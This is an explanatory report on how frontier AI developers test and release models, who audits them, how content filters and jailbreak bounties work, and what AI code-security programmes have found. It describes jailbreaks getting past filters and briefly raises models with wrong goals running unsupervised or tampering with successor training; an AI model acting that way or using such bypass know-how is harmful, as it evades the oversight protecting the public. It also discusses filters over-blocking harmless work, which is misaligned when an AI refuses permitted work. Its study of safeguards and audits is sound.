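# AI developers' safety work, their self-regulation, and what an independent audit would need to show

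## Background: who builds, who decides and who checks

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also build tools that make AI and other software safer. Some of these tools block requests for help with weapons, and others search code for flaws that an attacker could use. One could easily conclude that if a company's safety tools work, the public can trust the company to regulate itself. Self-regulation means that the company writes, applies and enforces the rules for its own conduct.

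A good filter is some reason to trust the company that built it, because building one takes money, skilled staff and a wish to prevent harm, and a company without those would be a poor candidate for trust. But a filter is only a product, and trusting the company also means trusting its decisions, many of which it makes where no outsider can watch. To judge whether a good filter justifies that trust, a reader needs to know what these companies do before they release a product, what exactly they claim, and who can check.

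### From training to release

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of such companies, counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. Today's frontier models will therefore drop out in time unless their developers improve them. The definition includes companies that greatly extend an existing frontier model, for instance by training it further or connecting it to new tools, but not the many businesses that only build products on someone else's model.

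A developer trains a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers until it predicts text well, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The developer may release the model to the public months later, or never. OpenAI describes its own process from research to release in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). During research, it keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments that limit what a model can reach. When staff begin to use a model inside the company, OpenAI tests its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. For release to customers, the company adds protections against misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

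Outsiders easily overlook the middle stage, internal use. A developer's staff may already be using a model to write code or run experiments when no customer has seen it. Brundage and colleagues count such use as deployment if the model does direct, economically relevant work. They add that a developer might keep its most dangerous systems for internal use only, or offer selected customers a version with fewer restrictions. Tests of the public product would reveal little about either.

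Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further, arguing that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise during internal use. A model with the wrong goals might start running unsupervised inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, says that until recently outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. According to Apollo, such tests could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, since it was preparing to place its own staff inside developers. But its point about timing holds regardless, because a test in the last weeks before release is too late to prevent anything that happened in the months before.

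The release gate is the point at which a person or committee inside the company decides whether a model may go forward. Several developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. Such a policy is binding only if it constrains the decision at the release gate. The people making that decision work for a company that has already paid for the model. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting conflict of interest, in which a developer pursues capability, speed and market position while also deciding when its own system is too risky to release. They note that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or to sign off early. Customers cannot tell from using the released product whether that happened.

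### Three kinds of claim

Developers and their supporters make claims of different kinds, and the evidence for one kind can be excellent while another has almost none.

A content filter is a separate model or rule that reads what goes into or comes out of an AI system and blocks what it classes as harmful. The claim that a filter blocks a certain kind of request is a claim about a tool, and anyone with suitable access can test it by sending a few hundred such requests and counting how many get through. The result holds only for the requests, filter version and settings that the tester used.

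"We do not release a model that fails the test" is a claim about a developer's conduct. To verify it, a checker would need the test results for every model, the dates, the names of those who made each decision, and some assurance that the list of models is complete. Sending requests to the filter, however many, would not be enough. The checker would also need to know what the developer means by "release". If it means release to customers, the developer could keep the promise while hundreds of its staff worked every day with a model that had failed.

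"Outside rules are unnecessary" is a conclusion about governance, that is, about how far society should trust or regulate a developer. It depends partly on the developer's conduct, but also on factors outside any one company: how bad a failure would be, who would be harmed, and what rival developers do. Brundage and colleagues point out that careful developers have higher costs, that less cautious ones can make similar claims more cheaply, and that the weakest firms can expose the public to harm whatever the best ones do. Even a perfect record at one developer would therefore not settle whether outside rules are needed.

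A case at Anthropic shows how much the first two kinds of claim can differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. Applied to contractors' conversations, the setting turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. A laboratory test could have accurately given the filter an excellent score throughout this period, but that score would have had no bearing on those conversations.

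Anthropic later used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message that people had sent in the affected period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The damage therefore appears to have been slight, though luck may have played a part, since Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. The company deserves some credit for disclosing the lapse, but its own staff and model carried out the review, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic if they want to rely on the result.

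### Who does the checking

Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification from evaluation, which people often confuse. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true, for example that the filter was on for every contractor. Evaluation is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, for example the share of dangerous requests that the filter stops. The developer, someone it hires or someone independent can do either, and it matters a good deal which of them does.

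A first-party check is one that a company makes of itself. Nobody else knows the systems as well, and most of what the public knows about frontier models comes from the developers' own tests. But the developers' conflict of interest makes these checks less credible. Brundage and colleagues also mention groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, which can mislead even honest people. Miles Brundage, the proposal's lead author, spent seven years at OpenAI. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that companies "kind of write their own rules". Kahn wrote in January 2026 that customers, businesses and governments had to trust what the developers reported about their tests, because nobody required the companies to run the tests or to report them to any particular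 standard.

A second-party check comes from an outsider whom the company chooses and pays. Factory inspectors use the term for a customer who checks a supplier, but among AI developers the outsider is more often hired. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work and had said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged in the announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. A hired evaluator may do honest and expert work and bring an outside view that the company lacks, but it also risks losing a client if its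 findings are unwelcome.

Payment is only one of the things that can give a developer power over an outside evaluator. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In a note on independence at the start of its account, METR (2026) stated that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI for the assessment it agreed to in November 2026, but under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they get any further access they request.

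A third-party check, in the strict sense, is done by someone whom the company neither picks nor pays and whose findings it cannot suppress. Brundage gave Kahn the example of vacuum cleaner batteries, which independent laboratories test against strict safety standards, so buyers need not take the maker's word that the machine will not catch fire. Frontier AI has no system as well established. The nearest equivalents are government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that these two tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders can find what insiders miss, but weaker evidence of control, because even a fully independent body's access can depend on the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review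 amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

Developers use "third party" more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) applies the term to evaluations by external experts the company invites. The label alone therefore shows only that the evaluator is not on the developer's staff. It is more useful to know who chose the evaluator, who paid, who decided what it could see, and who could withhold its findings.

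### Why developers cannot simply publish everything

One objection to publishing everything about developers' safety work, so that anyone can check it, is security. A full description of a filter, including the requests it misses, would show people how to get past it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold the details of how they think someone might use AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because those details could help an attacker.

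The other part concerns competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for keeping some safety information private: some could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. These reasons deserve different weight, because keeping information from attackers directly protects the public, while keeping it from rivals mainly protects the company, though it may also stop a dangerous method from spreading to less careful developers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers, who said that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

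That overlap can be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published account. The assessment reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to tell readers that much of the evidence was missing, but they could not retrace the reasoning behind its conclusions.

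Even full publication would not be enough. METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about what it meant. Raw records from inside a developer would be no easier for a member of the public to interpret. Selection is also a problem because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, companies rarely publish the precise conditions of a test or indicate whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. They still think that developers could and should publish more, but they argue that qualified people also need to see the confidential material and report a conclusion others can rely on.

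Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to that supplement because the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make structured claims that a checker could clearly confirm or refute. If outsiders must accept the private judgement of a few experts, the field cannot develop the standards it lacks. The objection is strongest for open-ended questions such as whether a system might try to escape, where experts disagree about what would count as evidence. It is much weaker for a claim such as "the filter was on", which has a definite answer that a trusted person could look up and report without revealing how the filter works.

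As of December 2026, outside evaluators have begun working inside two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms each developer agreed to. Anthropic describes METR's access as employee-like, while Transluce calls its own access at OpenAI "not comparable" to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found OpenAI's programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

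## Content filters: how they work and what their tests show

Outsiders can test a content filter with an ordinary account, so they need less help from the developer than they would to test most other safety measures. Tests of filters have therefore produced some of the best public evidence about developers' safety work. Anthropic has also published a fairly full description of how it builds its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers.

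### From a written policy to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter based on a plain-English policy called the "constitution". The policy lists kinds of content to block, such as how to buy or purify restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as high-school chemistry. The list of allowed content keeps the filter from treating a whole subject as dangerous.

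The team then used a language model to turn the policy into training examples. Anthropic had trained this model to be helpful but not to refuse, so it would write dangerous requests and answers as well as harmless ones. Software translated and reworded the examples and disguised some with known attack techniques, so that the filter would learn to recognise the same content in different forms. The team then trained the filter, another language model called a classifier, on these examples and on ordinary harmless conversations. The classifier scores how likely the content it reads is to be harmful.

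The 2025 design has one classifier for the user's request and another for the answer. Each time the main model writes a token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

A system can also take the milder step of passing the request to a less capable model instead of cutting off the answer. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, falls back to Opus 5 when its biology filter is triggered (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

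### Misses, false positives and the threshold

A filter can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, which engineers call a false positive. Each error has its own rate:

- miss rate = harmful requests let through ÷ all harmful requests
- false-positive rate = harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests

Moving a filter's threshold lowers either its miss rate or its false-positive rate and raises the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter scores a million harmless requests and a thousand harmful ones from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.9, it blocks 800 of the harmful requests and 500 of the harmless ones, so the miss rate is 20% and the false-positive rate is 0.05%. With the threshold at 0.5, it blocks 950 of the harmful requests and 4,000 of the harmless ones, so the miss rate falls to 5% and the false-positive rate rises to 0.4%. Even at that low false-positive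 rate, about four in five blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

A developer that reports only one of these rates tells readers very little, since a filter can catch every attack by blocking everything. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. One limit allowed the filter to raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

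For Fable 5, Anthropic set the filter's threshold so that it would block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin". The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter reaches material in the margin, most of which is harmless.

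The wide margin caused problems for independent testers, among others. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model at its launch, and that the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. Testers could not easily tell which model had answered them.

A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and misses, while moving the threshold only trades one for the other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, then rewrote the filter's constitution to spell out harmless uses and retrained the filter. In August 2026 it reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. It gave no figure for misses, writing only that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The drop is good news for students and patients, but without a miss rate it doesn't show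 how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a looser one.

### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their filter, and readers can easily credit one with the other's results.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all dangerous requests in a field. The attackers had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimated from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and none matched the unguarded model's detail on more than five.

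The team concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. This reasoning applies to a beginner who needs help throughout. An expert stuck on one step needs only one answer, so the absence of a universal jailbreak is less reassuring for experts.

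The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and the team called its refusal rates impractically high.

The later version was far less strict, ran on a smaller model and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it automatically with 5,681 attacks built from techniques kept out of its training. The model refused over 95% of the attacks with the filter and 14% without it. The filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 real conversations, though the increase was larger for chemistry questions. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

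Both results are real, but they come from different filters. The thousands of hours of human attacks are evidence for a filter that was too strict to use, and the paper's human testers never attacked the filter with modest drawbacks. In its summary of later work, Anthropic wrote that participants in a bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws, had discovered one universal jailbreak in its first-generation classifiers.

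### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the filter harder to bypass and reduce the computing power it needs. The earlier answer classifier judged each answer without the question, and some harmful answers look harmless on their own. So they built an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the question. It took 50% more computing power to run than the earlier pair of separate question and answer classifiers.

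To reduce computation, the team screened traffic in two stages. A lightweight classifier checks everything, and a more compute-intensive one checks only what the first flags. The first stage never refuses a request, so it can be oversensitive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces this two-stage approach to object-detection software from 2001.

In the final version, the cheap stage is a linear probe. The main model computes large sets of internal numbers as it writes, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them, which costs almost nothing. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic. For those conversations the system combined the two scores:

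final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions of a content filter. They recorded a high-risk flaw whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

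| Version | Filter's computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the final version of the filter, and none of them found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions. Anthropic estimated that the filter requires about 1% more computing.

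The new version clearly costs less, but it is less certain that it is stronger. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four high-risk flaws on average, so finding only one could be partly luck. The versions also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and payments over time.

Most of the drop in refusals probably has little to do with the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they built the last-generation design themselves, its rate was only 0.073%. Two of their intermediate versions refused even less than the final one.

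### A filter that anyone can download

Outsiders can test Anthropic's classifiers only through Anthropic's systems, but they can run OpenAI's filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, on their own computers. OpenAI released the model in two sizes, and its licence lets anyone use, modify and deploy the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

A Constitutional Classifier learns its policy in training, so Anthropic has to retrain it when the policy changes. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes in a written policy each time it runs and reasons from that policy to a label. Whoever runs the filter writes the policy, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) leaves the definitions and thresholds to them.

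Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reported that the larger version scored 46.3% for accuracy on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5, a much bigger general-purpose model. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, though less flexible, still did better on complex tasks. The 46.3% is not comparable with Anthropic's 95%, which measures resistance to attack rather than accuracy.

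The main advantage of a downloadable filter for outside testers is that the file stays the same. A university group can send it ten million requests and publish every miss, and anyone can repeat the test years later. By contrast, a developer can replace a filter on its own servers overnight, or close the accounts of people who attack it. Attackers also benefit from the download, since they can practise in private for as long as they like.

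Testing the downloadable filter does not test the protection on ChatGPT. Maginative reported that OpenAI uses the same approach internally, but OpenAI chooses the policy, threshold and other safeguards used there.

### Tests by outsiders

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have worked on Anthropic's filters since before the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave them several early versions, and their staff found a range of weaknesses before and after release.

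A filter's test results depend heavily on who attacks it. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some with substantial effort. The bounty results alone would have made the cascade look more robust than it was.

AISI has the longest public record. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also found that the work was getting harder. Jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took experts 40 times as long as it had with a model released six months earlier. In February 2026, AISI researchers reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that they had defeated both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the filter on requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. Both developers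 confirmed this.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared four developers under identical conditions in July 2026. It estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a method that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the figure below $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no such method and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI had earlier tested versions of Anthropic's filter, so it had a prior connection to one of the companies it ranked. It held some attacks back and warned that a good score does not certify a model as secure. The scores reflect each developer's safeguards as a whole, including the model's training to refuse, rather than filters alone.

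Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a single attempt at misuse succeeds. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported success rates for chemical misuse of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Even the lower rate matters if people can keep trying, because 50 independent attempts at 1.4% each would give an attacker about even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that monitors its accounts may stop someone long before the fiftieth.

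These results broadly support the developers' claim that their best filters have become much harder to beat. They don't show that any filter is unbeatable, and Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that making a model fully jailbreak-proof was probably impossible. The results are hard to compare more exactly because one tester counts hours, another dollars and a third the success rate of single attempts, and "universal" has several definitions. The public learns of some outside verdicts only from the developer. For example, Anthropic reported that CAISI considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but its announcement gave no figures from CAISI's tests.

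### Policy choices inside the filter

Before engineers can measure how well a filter follows its policy, someone has to decide what the policy forbids. According to the list Anthropic has published for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, the filter should block ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies, and techniques for evading security software, although Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques. Anthropic also blocks penetration testing, in which an organisation has experts try to break into its own systems, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

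Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and is much less strict about other flaws. Some forbidden requests may therefore become acceptable when a competitor releases a stronger model. A security expert could disagree with where any of these lines is drawn without finding an error in the engineering.

The choice of threshold also determines who is harmed by a filter's mistakes. In June 2026, the US government influenced that choice. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. It argued that the researchers had unlocked only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but it still trained a stricter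 filter, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the new filter blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic was right about the danger, the extra false alarms for programmers brought only a small gain in safety.

Developers also decide whether to tell users that a safeguard has acted. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Anthropic gave up a hidden safeguard in Fable 5 after researchers objected that it could spoil their results without their knowledge. A visible safeguard is easier to get around, so it has to block more harmless requests to be as effective as a hidden one.

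Some customers are exempt from the filter. Anthropic lets certain users work with models whose output its classifiers do not restrict, after staff check their organisation and its information security. OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected life-science institutions. Such exemptions can be sensible, since a vaccine researcher has to discuss pathogens. But a block rate measured from an ordinary account does not apply to exempt customers, nor did it apply to the contractors whose conversations Anthropic left unfiltered by mistake. To know what share of use a filter covers, an outsider would need the list of exemptions and the traffic under each.

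### What a good result establishes

Even a careful test applies only to the kind of request, configuration and date it covered, and results can vary widely between kinds of request. Drawing on AISI's testing, Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that defeating safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content.

The configuration includes the software around the classifier. In the 2025 bounty programme, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an installation fault that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

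Test results also go out of date as attackers learn. In later tests by Cunningham and colleagues, four attacks on the previous-generation design drew answers to every target question, and attackers needed 27 hours on average to find one such attack.

These tests measure how much dangerous detail an answer contains, not real-world harm, and Sharma and colleagues admit that their grading did not reliably distinguish harmless background knowledge from information that someone could act on. The tests also don't show what attackers do after a refusal. FAR.AI expects most attackers to try another company's model, and in its tests $58 was enough to find an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field tested.

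## Code-security tools: how they work and what outsiders can verify

A code-security tool is an AI system that searches software for flaws an attacker could use and may propose repairs. Frontier developers sell these tools and also run them on other people's software. Outsiders can therefore check some of this work more easily than they can check a content filter, which runs inside the developer's own service. If a tool reports a flaw in a web browser, for example, the browser's makers can check whether the report is right.

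### From source code to a repair

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, from October 2025, describes how the tool works. Aardvark, which OpenAI renamed Codex Security in March 2026, first reads a project's whole source code repository. From this it writes a threat model, a description of how the software works and what it needs to protect. It then checks the existing code and each new change for places where the code fails to provide that protection.

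The tool tests a suspected flaw by trying to trigger it in a sandbox, where a crash does no harm. It also drafts a repair, called a patch, and a person decides whether to use it. In open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and copy, that person is a maintainer, often a volunteer.

One flaw Claude found was in NSS, a security library that Firefox uses. The code had room for 22 items of a certain kind, but it could receive 23. A tool can detect such a mismatch by reading the code, run the program in a sandbox to see whether the extra item makes it fail, and propose making room for one more.

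Older tools search for known patterns or use fuzzing, which feeds a program vast numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. A fuzzer rarely raises a false alarm, because a crash backs each report, but it can miss flaws that cause no crash. A language model can follow data from one file to another and detect, for example, that a programmer forgot to check a user's permissions. It can also produce a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* explains that the tool rates its confidence that each flaw it reports is real.

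Google combines the two methods. When OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, finds a crash, it passes the details to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind AI agent that works out a repair. Google's *From finding to fixing* argues that scanners relying on AI alone often have a high rate of false positives and cost too much for most projects to run continuously. Another Google AI agent, Big Sleep, looks for new flaws. In 2024 it found one in the database software SQLite before the flaw reached an official release.

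### The main programmes

OpenAI has tested its tool mainly on customers' code. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reported that in 30 days the tool had scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws. For open-source software, OpenAI works with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers check the findings and help maintainers with repairs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) in the programme's first week in June. A later running tally by Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, with 466 repairs accepted and 213 awaiting a decision.

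Anthropic opened a limited preview of its scanner, Claude Code Security, in February 2026. Its successor, Claude Security, went into public beta that spring. Within three weeks, customers had used it to patch over 2,100 flaws.

Anthropic's larger effort is Project Glasswing, which began on April 7, 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) listed Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in a month. One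 partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

### The gap between finding and fixing

Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for November 2:

| Stage | Findings | Who had judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | In most cases, only Claude |
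| Reviewed | 6,376 | Security firms that Anthropic engaged |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | For 3,225 of these, no outside firm |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers, who had at least replied |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers, who had released a repair |

By this count, about one in eight reported flaws had a fix. Critics have used a lower figure. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger, the itemised record behind the dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck also found that the number marked fixed had risen by only 15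 since early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings.

The ledger's count of 217 fixed flaws is probably too low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's dashboard and notes that the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, while the ledger marks only 217 of them as "fixed". An earlier VulnCheck review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), shows the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard's total was 421 and the ledger's was 202. Between September and November, maintainers therefore patched 208 more flaws by the dashboard's count, compared with 15 by the ledger's. Even 208 is very few beside the thousands of new candidates.

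The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. They show that Anthropic had counted many bugs twice, which is a fault in its totals. VulnCheck also seems to have misread them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Garrity had better evidence of delay in September, when he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

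Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment, but its May update had given three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. Some had fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. The reports were also adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down.

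The first reason no longer explains the unpatched reports from May, though many other reports were still recent in November. The third reason has better support. Companies using Claude Security patched flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects did, and Anthropic says this is because open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. AI has made flaws easier to find, but someone still has to understand each report, write a repair that breaks nothing else and get it to users. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, notes that in March 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies contributed $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers with this work.

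### What outsiders can confirm

A maintainer who receives a bug report can follow its steps and see whether the program fails. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. These ratings are useful evidence because Mozilla knows the code and has to deal with the consequences if they are wrong.

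Anyone with the skill can read a fix to open-source software. Trail of Bits's tally links most of its entries to public pull requests, where readers can compare the code before and after and often see what the maintainers thought of the change. They don't need an OpenAI account or OpenAI's consent. By contrast, outside testers of a filter usually have to work through the developer's service and can't see which customers are exempt.

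Flaws that are still secret are harder to check, since publishing them would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different string. After the waiting period, Anthropic publishes the text, and anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that it matches the one published earlier.

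A match proves that Anthropic has not rewritten the finding since it published the hash. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious. It also doesn't prove when Claude found the flaw, because the dates come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the date the hash first appeared. About 30,600 of the 37,966 candidates have no ledger entry.

Flaws in private software leave much less public evidence. Cornelißen points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Outsiders must therefore take the word of Anthropic and its partners for the figure of more than ten thousand serious flaws. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, but called it "a big problem" that Anthropic would not release details and expected people to trust it.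 Anthropic has since published details of more than a hundred open-source flaws, which answers part of his complaint, but the partners' results remain largely private.

### False reports and missed flaws

Anthropic's dashboard reports a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed as real. The firms had reviewed only 17% of all candidates and prioritized those that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. It also counts as valid any bug that someone had already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes and says the number of patches is a more reliable measure.

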